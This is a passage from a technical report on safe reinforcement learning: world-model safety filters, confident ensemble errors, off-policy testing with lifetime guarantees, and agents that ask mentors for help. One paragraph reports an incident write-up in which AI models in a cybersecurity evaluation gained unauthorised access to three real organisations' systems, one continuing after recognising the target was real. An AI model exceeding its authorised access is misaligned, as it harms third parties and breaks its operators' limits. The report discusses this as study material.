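Robustness did not always reduce reward in these experiments. RAMU earned 8% more than ordinary safe training, because a policy tuned to one environment also loses reward when the environment changes. But RAMU earned less than domain randomization of the right property, which was better informed, and slightly more than the stricter method, which was more cautious. SPiDR can also lose reward by avoiding places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

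The methods differ more in computation. RAMU only has to sort five estimates per recorded step and needs no extra simulators. SPiDR needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and $n$ extra predictions per step, which a graphics processor can make in parallel. RNPG has to re-evaluate the worst case at every iteration. On four small problems, without a graphics processor, it took between 49 and 177 seconds, and EpiRC-PGS took about two to six times as long. The problem that took 49 seconds has only six states, and RNPG was the only method Ganguly and colleagues tested that found a policy within the budget for it. They also adapted RNPG to neural networks and again met the budget on a cart-pole task, but their guarantee on the number of iterations doesn't cover that version.

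## When the model is confident and wrong

SPiDR's penalty misses any mistake that all its simulators share. Ensembles of learned models have the same weakness, as does every other method that treats disagreement as a warning.

Suppose a car learns to brake without ever pressing the pedal more than halfway. Up to that point, pressing twice as hard slows the car twice as fast, and half pressure slows it at 4 m/s². Five networks train on these records and predict 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 m/s² at full pressure. At those rates, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would stop in 24.4 to 25.6 metres. But the road has only enough grip for 4 m/s², so pressing harder makes no difference and the car needs 50 metres. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, all five networks predict that the car will stop in time. Even a planner that scores each plan by the worst of the five predictions will accept a plan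 to brake at full pressure.

### How networks come to agree on a mistake

The networks agree because they have much in common. Each trains on a different resample of the same records, and no resample can include a harder press than the car ever made. They also share an architecture, and networks built from the most common type of unit extend in straight lines far beyond their data, so they tend to continue the same trend. They receive the same inputs too, so if those leave out the condition of the road, no network can respond to it. In the example, their different starting weights produce a spread of about 5%, while the error is 100%. More networks of the same kind would probably make the same mistake.

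Planning can make this worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 400 equally good plans, and the model's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about three standard deviations. A pessimistic score corrects for this only where the networks disagree, and disagreement tends to shrink as training data grow, as in the CoinRun experiments, whether or not the new data cover the danger.

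A model that works from camera images can go wrong in another way. It compresses each image into a short code, called a latent state, and predicts how the code will change. Wang and colleagues warn that the code may lose information about hazards or be the same for two different situations. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety. If the code leaves out the sheen of ice on a road, the networks that use the code cannot disagree about the ice.

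### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar ground

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement still tracks error in a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The RSSM is the world model in Dreamer, a widely used method for learning from images. While the agent acts, each new image corrects the model's code. An imagined run has no images, so the model predicts each code from the one before.

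They trained an RSSM and a variant with discrete codes on four simulated tasks, one swinging up a pole on a cart and three making different bodies run or hop. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next code. For each trained model, they took the ten starting states where the ensemble disagreed least and the ten where it disagreed most. They used the model to predict ten runs of 50 steps from each state, then carried out the same actions in the simulator to see where the body went.

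The gap between imagined and actual body positions grew in both groups, but disagreement stayed low from familiar starts and soon fell to the same low level from unfamiliar starts, where it had begun high. In plots of the codes, the imagined runs moved towards familiar regions even when the real motion did not. Berger and colleagues compared this with an ensemble that predicts body positions directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, but its high disagreement at least gave a warning.

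Disagreement might have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme values, and more ordinary values tend to follow extreme ones. But that does not explain why the error kept growing while disagreement was low. The evidence for the drift is visual, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

The imagined runs also systematically overestimated reward, probably because the regions the model has learned best are those that a successful policy visits. The paper plots the size of this bias but doesn't give a number for it. The reward predictions were accurate when new images corrected the code at every step.

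Because of this bias, when a robot is about to fall, its model could predict that it will regain its stride, with a high reward and little uncertainty. A penalty on disagreement, like the one in ActSafe's camera version, would fade as the imagined run went on. Berger and colleagues did not count accidents, so how much harm the bias causes is unknown. They suspect that it comes from how these models learn their codes, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

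### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example of a false recovery. A simulated car drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain danger zone. When the model simulates a drive into the zone, it predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe. The paper's method, UNISafe, treats this uncertain jump as a failure.

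UNISafe is a safety filter. Like ISDAC, it switches from the robot's task policy to a fallback policy when a safety value falls too low. The safety value of a code $z$ is based on a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. It is roughly the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. UNISafe replaces the margin with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

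where $u$ measures the ensemble's disagreement about the step that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the step was too uncertain. Because the safety value depends on the lowest margin, a single uncertain step can mark a run as unsafe even if every later code looks familiar. This should make UNISafe less vulnerable to the drift that Berger and colleagues found, as long as the networks disagree at the moment the run leaves familiar ground.

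Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives limits from the ranking of held-out data:

1. They set aside trajectories from the same source as the training data.
2. For each trajectory, they find the level that $u$ stays below on all but a small, chosen share of steps.
3. They rank these levels and use one near the top as $\epsilon$.

With 99 trajectories and a 5% error rate, $\epsilon$ is the 95th smallest level. A new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95% chance of staying below $\epsilon$ on all but that small share of steps. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how often UNISafe misses something unfamiliar, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar examples.

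Seo and colleagues tested the threshold on the simulated car, using 1,000 training trajectories that never entered the danger zone. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%. They also tried measuring unfamiliarity by how rare a situation was in the training data. This measure recognised 87% of unsafe states when based on the code and action together, but only 56% when based on the code alone, because the code after a false jump looks familiar.

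In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

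Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower on a real robot arm. UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that covered only known failures. They do not claim it prevents all failures, and they note that a model can be wrong even about familiar steps.

### Correcting from the last mistake

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a case in which UNISafe fails to detect a change in the environment. A simulated car entered a slippery patch, where it traveled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside it, and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. As with the extra-wide car in CARL's driving task, the inputs looked familiar even though the environment had changed.

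The model's predictions did fail inside the patch, though, and Cao and Bansal use those failures as the warning. At each step, their filter calculates

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert,$$

the distance between the code $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted and the code $z_t$ inferred once the new image arrives. From the errors so far, it sets a radius around the next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the code with the lowest safety value, and the fallback takes over if that value is too low. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

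The radius is a quantile of past errors, chosen so that a share $\alpha_t$ of them lie outside it. After each step, the filter updates this share:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the filter adapts. In the robot experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. An error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next radius, while one inside raises it by 0.01. One error outside cancels out four inside, so in the long run about one error in five falls outside. A cap on the radius, calibrated on held-out trajectories, stops the search from reaching codes that match no real situation. The filter starts at the cap, so it is most cautious before it has any data.

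On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They delayed the camera images or changed the length of the model's time step. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes, while UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled.

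A real robot arm replayed recorded actions under four filters in 480 runs of a task, tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, the proposed filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many runs, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action.

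The method's guarantee is fairly weak. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that at most $0.3 + 17/T$ of the errors over $T$ steps fall outside the radius. In a run of 100 steps, that allows up to 47% of errors to fall outside. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, and it covers prediction errors, not accidents.

The main limitation is that the filter can respond only after it detects a mistake. In the braking example, the model makes its first mistake when the pedal passes halfway. If the filter checks 15 times a second, like the one on the real arm, the car has travelled 1.3 metres by the next check. The car then has less than 29 metres left and needs almost 49 to stop. Testing the brakes earlier on an empty road would have revealed the error harmlessly, but the filter does not plan tests. The filter also can't detect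 a hazard that the encoder leaves out, because it compares two codes from the same world model.

Even when evidence of a mistake arrives in time, an agent may explain it away. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's AI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and for much of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, another considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and the third eventually stopped. Anthropic notes that the third was its most recent model, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

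### Training against plausible errors

Another approach prepares for model errors during training. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on friction that the camera cannot detect. A world model can learn that both results are possible, but an ordinary safety filter averages over them.

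Their method, LUCID, trains the filter against an adversary, a second network that shifts the model's predictions towards the least safe outcomes. The safety value becomes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \min_{f \in \mathcal F(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The safety policy chooses an action $a$, and the adversary responds with the worst prediction $f$ in an allowed set $\mathcal F(z,a)$. A prediction in this set must stay within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's own prediction and must rarely lead to codes unlike those in training. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate both limits by conformal prediction, using the highest value that each held-out trajectory reaches.

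LUCID was first tested on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random. With an ordinary filter, 11.4% of runs failed, compared with 3.8% with LUCID. When the car was instead pushed sideways and forward at random, 21.8% of runs failed with the ordinary filter and 2.1% with LUCID. A simpler method, which draws ten predictions and plans for the worst of them, had failure rates of 6.1% in the steering test and 3.4% in the pushing test.

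In a second simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied and were hidden from the robot. Seo and Bajcsy ran two task policies 2,000 times each, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation.

| Filter | Success, reinforcement | Failure, reinforcement | Success, imitation | Failure, imitation |
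|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Ordinary | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |
| LUCID, unfamiliar codes allowed | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |

In the real egg task, Seo and Bajcsy put different tapes on the spatula to vary its friction. They report that LUCID's safety filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. They also used LUCID to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a pretrained policy, which raised the success rate from 35% to 70% (from 7 to 14 successes, with 20 trials per method). If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time.

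LUCID's protection depends on the model's uncertainty estimate. Suppose the model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the adversary shifts only its mean, by $\Delta$. The divergence is then $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the divergence is limited to 2, the adversary can shift the mean by at most $2\sigma$. In the braking example, if the model predicts 8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, the adversary can lower the prediction only to 7.8, still far above the true value of 4. LUCID therefore guards well against outcomes within the model's estimated uncertainty but does little when the model is confidently wrong. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the adversary cannot produce outcomes the model has not learned to represent.

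### When caution fails too

Too much caution can stop an agent from finishing its task without making it much safer. In the block-pulling task, the version of UNISafe that did not separate out noise failed 2 percentage points less often than the standard version, but it succeeded 18 points less often. When LUCID's adversary could use unfamiliar codes, the robot never finished the pouring task, yet with one policy it still failed in 43% of runs. The filter probably predicted failure after every action and so had no basis for choosing a safer one.

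Even a well-calibrated filter can prevent failures mainly by leaving tasks unfinished. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs of the pouring task, each under 20 physical conditions. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 avoided failure in every condition, compared with 10 without a filter, but the overall success rate only rose from 33% to 34%. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because the robot is still intact and can try again. That is reasonable for a robot arm near a vase, but not for a car that will be hit by a lorry if it stops.

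In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, the UNISafe filter's fallback took over when disagreement was high, but it often moved the arm into other unfamiliar positions. Disagreement stayed high there, so the arm stalled. The researchers suspect that this task produces more disagreement than the car example because it involves more varied movements and contacts.

Calibration on old data doesn't prevent confident errors, because its limit on false alarms applies only to trajectories like those in the calibration set. New lighting might push every step above the threshold, and a slippery floor might push none above it. The filter also changes which trajectories occur. Cao and Bansal note that calibration data may contain no recovery actions, so their guarantee may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

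Caution can also keep an agent from gathering the data it needs. Suppose a delivery robot's networks disagree about a gravel path that is safe. UNISafe would keep the robot off the path, so the robot would never collect the data that would settle the disagreement. Cao and Bansal's filter is less prone to this because it doesn't avoid places just for being unfamiliar, and its radius can shrink as predictions prove accurate. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could reward the agent for exploring where uncertainty is high, but that would push the robot towards the places UNISafe avoids. ActSafe's pessimistic cost limit balances exploration and caution, but only if its uncertainty estimate is reliable. Otherwise the robot needs information from outside its own model, which it could get by asking for help.

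## Safety guarantees that do not rest on the training environments

Suppose an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to its goal and the other to a fatal drop. If a coin toss decided which door is which, any way of choosing would end in the drop half the time. So for every learner, at least one arrangement of the doors leaves it no more than a 50% chance of survival. Training in simulators doesn't change this unless they contain information about these particular doors. If the fatal door was on the left in every training environment, the agent will confidently take the right-hand door, and it will fall if the doors are reversed in the real building.

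*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a version of this problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely try an action it has never taken, but if it avoids that action, it may miss the high reward. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, and this assumption is sometimes implicit in how they measure performance. If they compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, an agent stuck with low reward counts as a complete success, because no other action there would do any better.

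An agent that can't recover from errors needs information from the target environment. This information can come from a controller that already runs safely there or from a mentor who knows what to do.

### Judging a new policy on an old controller's data

Many robots and industrial systems already have a controller that works, though perhaps slowly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for deciding from such a controller's records whether a policy trained in simulation may replace it. The new policy, called the candidate, takes no action in the target environment until it has passed a test. Candidates can come from any training method, including SPiDR.

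The test estimates the candidate's cost by importance weighting. Suppose the old controller brakes early on 80% of approaches and late on 20%, and each late approach has a cost of 1. If the candidate would brake late half the time, late braking is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common under the candidate, so each recorded late approach counts 2.5 times. The old controller's average cost is 0.2, and the weighted average is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which equals the candidate's average cost.

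In a run of many steps, the weight on each cost is the product of the ratios up to that step:

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i\le t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t .$$

Here $\pi$ is the old controller, $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ the discount on later costs and $H$ the length of the run. The formula contains no model of the target because the floor responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio. So although a bad simulator can produce bad candidates, it can't make the test pass them more often than it should.

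The old controller has to choose its actions partly at random, though. If it always brakes at the same point, its records contain no information about braking later, and calculating the ratio for late braking would mean dividing by zero.

### Why the new policy must stay close to the old one

The product of the ratios can become very large or very small over a long run. If the candidate is 1.05 times as likely as the old controller to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If the ratio is 0.95 instead, the weight falls to about 0.006. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, and the test needs a very large amount of data to average them out.

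Dejavu limits the problem by penalising the candidate, during training in simulation, for diverging from the old controller. Its test then caps the product of the per-step ratios, at about 2.7 in the experiments. If the ratio is 1.05 at every step, the product exceeds this cap after 21 steps. If it is 1.001, the product almost reaches the cap after 1,000 steps. A large improvement therefore has to be made as a series of small ones, each with its own test.

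Tangri and Calliess show that capping the ratio at each step before multiplying can prevent the test from detecting increases in cost. With a cap of 1 per step, the test cannot detect any of the cost that the candidate adds to the old controller's.

### Betting that the candidate is safe

An average from limited data may be low by luck, so the test needs an upper bound on the candidate's true expected cost. An ordinary 95% bound assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance. If the designer checks the bound after every run and stops as soon as it looks good, each check raises the chance of passing an unsafe candidate.

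Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the designer checks it. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After run $n$, the capital becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big).$$

$Y_n$ is the weighted cost of the run, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale. The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_n$ before seeing the run. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the expected gain from each bet is zero or negative, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The test therefore passes the candidate when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

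For example, with $\alpha = 0.0125$ the capital must reach 80. Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and the stake is always 0.625. A zero-cost run multiplies the capital by 1.125, so 38 such runs in a row are enough. A run with the highest possible cost halves the capital, and it takes about six zero-cost runs to recover the loss. The real method varies the stake with the spread of the costs.

### A budget for every test there will ever be

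A deployed system may test new candidates for years. If every test allowed the same chance of error, those chances would add up, as they did for the fifty policies tested earlier.

Dejavu instead fixes one budget for the whole series. With a budget of 0.05, it releases 0.05/(1 × 2) = 0.025 first, then 0.05/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.0083, then 0.0042, 0.0025 and so on. The first $n$ amounts add up to $0.05 \times n/(n+1)$, so the total never exceeds 0.05.

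Each share covers all the tests against one old controller. Dejavu divides the first share, 0.025, into 0.0125 for the first candidate, 0.00625 for a second if the first fails, about 0.0021 for a third, and so on. Dejavu can test later candidates on the same data that earlier ones failed on.

When a candidate passes and becomes the new controller, its share carries over to the next test. If the first candidate passes, the next test gets that candidate's 0.0125 plus two thirds of the newly released 0.0083, or about 0.018. If every candidate passes, the level rises towards 0.032 instead of shrinking. Carrying the share over is valid because the guarantee concerns the first mistake. If the new controller is safe, the test that passed it made no mistake, and if it's unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later tests can't make it fail again.

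### What the proof assumes

Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit is at most the lifetime budget plus the chance that the first controller was unsafe. The proof has four main assumptions:

1. The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
2. The product of the ratios never exceeds the cap.
3. Nobody trains or selects a candidate using data or test results from the current controller.
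4. The first controller is safe, either by construction or because its own runs have passed a similar test.

None of these requirements concerns the quality of the simulator. The third is stricter than it looks because it stops the designer from correcting the simulator with the current controller's data and then testing the improved candidate on that controller. The proof also needs independent runs from the same distribution of starting states, in an environment that doesn't change. The limit applies only to expected cost, so an individual run can exceed it.

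The second assumption did not fully hold in the experiments. All of the total weight should remain after capping, but Tangri and Calliess found that an average of 80%, 92% and 98% remained on their three benchmarks. The missing weight makes a candidate look safer than it is.

Their bound on this error can be large. On the benchmark with 80%, losing a fifth of the weight at every step would allow an error of 20 in a cost whose limit is 5. The actual bound is probably lower, because the cap removes less weight early in a run, when costs count most. But the proof as it stands doesn't cover those policies, so the evidence for their safety is the measured results.

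### Three benchmarks and ten million steps

The first benchmark is the half-cheetah with a speed limit. In the second, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and in the third, an agent crosses a small frozen lake while avoiding icy squares. All three target environments are simulated. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. On the lake, for example, the success setting for moves was 0.5 in training but between 0.3 and 0.4 in the target.

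They ran each method with 20 random seeds and set a total failure allowance of 0.1, of which 0.025 was for the initial policy. Dejavu stayed within its allowance on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the target, earned the most but often deployed policies over the limit. An older testing method, high-confidence policy improvement, was safe but hardly improved on the policy it started with.

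SPiDR was also safe but received less reward than Dejavu. SPiDR used no target data in the main comparison, but the researchers had first tried four or five penalty weights per benchmark on versions of the target.

Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the guarantee. Even if none of the twenty runs led to an unsafe deployment, the counting rule for clean records would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 14%, above the guaranteed 10%. The comparison is better evidence that Dejavu can improve a policy without obvious harm than that its failure rate is within the guaranteed limit.

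Dejavu's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. It used an average of about 9.6 million steps per seed in the target environment for the half-cheetah, 8.7 million for the navigation task and 0.8 million for the lake. A robot that acts 20 times a second would have to run continuously for five and a half days to collect 9.6 million steps. The old controller collects nearly all of these data during its normal work, so they add little risk, but the improvement is slow.

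The paper's formulas show why the half-cheetah needs so much data. With the cap at 2.7, a run's weighted cost could be anywhere from 0 to about 272, while the limit is 5, so a single run without any cost is weak evidence that a candidate is under the limit. At the level of the first test, a candidate whose true cost is half the limit needs at least 850 runs of 1,000 steps on average before it passes. Candidates closer to the limit need more runs, and a candidate whose true cost is over the limit should not pass no matter how much data is collected.

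### Choosing among simulated policies by cautious trials

Dejavu needs a controller that already works in the target environment. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) starts with only a simulator and lets the robot try policies itself, but chooses each trial cautiously.

In one SafeAPT example, a robot has to hit a hockey puck to a given spot on a surface of unknown friction. In simulation, SafeAPT builds a large collection of policies that send the puck to many different places. It tests each policy under a range of frictions and other conditions and records its lowest safety score. When two policies send the puck to roughly the same place, it keeps the one with the higher score. The collection covers many possible goals, so the designer doesn't have to know the real one in advance.

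On the real robot, two Gaussian processes learn how reward and safety differ from the simulated values. Each starts by predicting that reality will match the simulator, and corrects its predictions after every trial, most strongly for similar policies. If $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score of a policy and $\sigma_c$ the uncertainty, the robot may try it only if

$$\mu_c - \kappa\sigma_c \ge \lambda ,$$

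where $\kappa$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ is the safety limit. Among the policies that qualify, the robot tries the one with the highest expected improvement in reward.

Suppose the limit is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 2, and a policy scored 0.9 in simulation with an uncertainty of 0.15. Its cautious estimate is $0.9 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, so it qualifies. If a similar policy then turns out to be much less safe than it was in simulation, the first policy's predicted score might fall to 0.6 and its uncertainty to 0.1. Its cautious estimate would then be $0.6 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, which is below the limit, so the robot would not try it.

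Kaushik and colleagues report that SafeAPT found good policies within minutes of real interaction and that, compared with three baselines, it broke the safety limit less. It is far quicker than Dejavu but offers weaker protection. On the first trial, $\mu_c$ comes entirely from the simulator and $\sigma_c$ from an assumption about how wrong the simulator might be. SafeAPT therefore can't get past the two doors if the simulator has swapped them, because it discovers the error only by opening one. It suits cases where a few violations are tolerable and nearby policies behave alike.

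### A pessimist with a mentor

A mentor can show the agent which action to take before anything goes wrong. The agent still needs a rule for when to ask, because it is of little use if the mentor has to make every decision.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that holds a belief over complete models of the world. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

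$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M_\beta} V_\nu^\pi ,$$

where $\mathcal M_\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one guess at the mentor's policy from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the example of the two doors, the left door is fatal in one plausible model and the right door is fatal in another. If a fatal door ends all reward, each door has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent lets the mentor choose.

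Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more often.

The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a warehouse fire. The agent's models include one that matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, this model fits every observation as well as the true model does. If $\beta$ is high enough, it therefore stays in the set, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

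The designer never has to describe the fire. This is a real advantage over most methods in this report, which need someone to label catastrophes or assign them a cost. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the model that ends all reward after $E$. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which says nothing about a probability. A bound of 1% would require $\beta = 0.99999$. A period in which the mentor makes every decision can help by raising the agent's belief in the true model before it takes over.

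Pessimism of this kind also stops the agent from causing good things that have never happened. The theorem doesn't cover the mentor's own mistakes, and once the mentor has caused an event, it gives no further protection against that event. The agent's set of models must include a correct model of the world. The agent is impractical because it can be run only with very simple sets of models, and the results about performance and asking hold only in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps needed. Still, the theorem shows that an agent can avoid dangers nobody has listed if it is pessimistic enough and has someone to ask.

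### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no world-models and prove results for a finite number of steps. At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe at that step with probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

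The probability of surviving the whole run is the product over all steps. Small risks accumulate over the steps, so it isn't enough for the average risk to become small. The shortfall compared with the mentor, called the regret, is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for this total to approach zero as the run length $T$ grows, while the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of the steps.

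In general, an agent cannot guarantee its safety if it rarely asks its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps in which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly won't survive where the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides the possible situations into sections, each with its own right action, so an answer about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions. It gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. In one version of the construction, a wrong action has an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 wrong actions is about one in 77,000.

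The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known set that an agent could learn from if mistakes did no lasting harm. The set can't contain a separate arbitrary answer for every tiny section. Under this assumption, the agent can use a fairly simple algorithm:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. At random moments it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered differently.
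2. At other times it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The first step limits the number of mistakes, and the third limits the harm each one does, because the agent copies an answer only from a situation close to the current one.

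Ignoring logarithms, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature and a million steps, the agent asks at random in 10% of steps, and whenever there is no matching answer within a distance of 0.0001. The table shows how the number of random questions alone grows with the number of features.

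| Features | Random questions in a million steps | Run length at which they fall to 10% of steps | Increase in run length that halves the bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $10^6$ | 8 times |
| 2 | 251,000 | $10^{10}$ | 32 times |
| 5 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ | 2,048 times |
| 10 | 720,000 | $10^{42}$ | about 2 million times |

A robot that needs ten numbers to describe its situation would therefore depend on its mentor for any realistic length of time. The share of random questions also stays constant within a run, because the algorithm sets it from the run's planned length. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but in a complicated task no designer could provide a mentor for long enough to benefit.

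### When similar situations need different answers

Copying an answer from one situation to another is safe only if the situations are alike in the ways that matter. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert .$$

If $L$ is 0.5 and two situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's answer from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

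Hidden environment variables can break this assumption. Suppose a dry bend and an icy one look identical to the agent's sensors, and a mentor who can see the ice recommends a different speed for each. The distance between the two situations is zero, but the dry-road speed is dangerous on ice, so no value of $L$ satisfies the assumption. The agent also has no reason to ask the mentor, because the icy bend looks familiar. Ensembles had the same weakness on the slippery patch, and adding a mentor doesn't fix it unless the agent can also sense the missing feature.

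*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to ordinary tasks, where actions change the future state and the agent should earn reward as well as survive. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero, in a single run with no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who follows their own path from the same start, so an agent that falls down the drop can't count as a success. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so that an agent with enough time could ask about every one, but a real robot will probably never be in exactly the same state twice.

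The average shortfall in reward shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten, so the extension has the same practical problem.

### Experiments on asking

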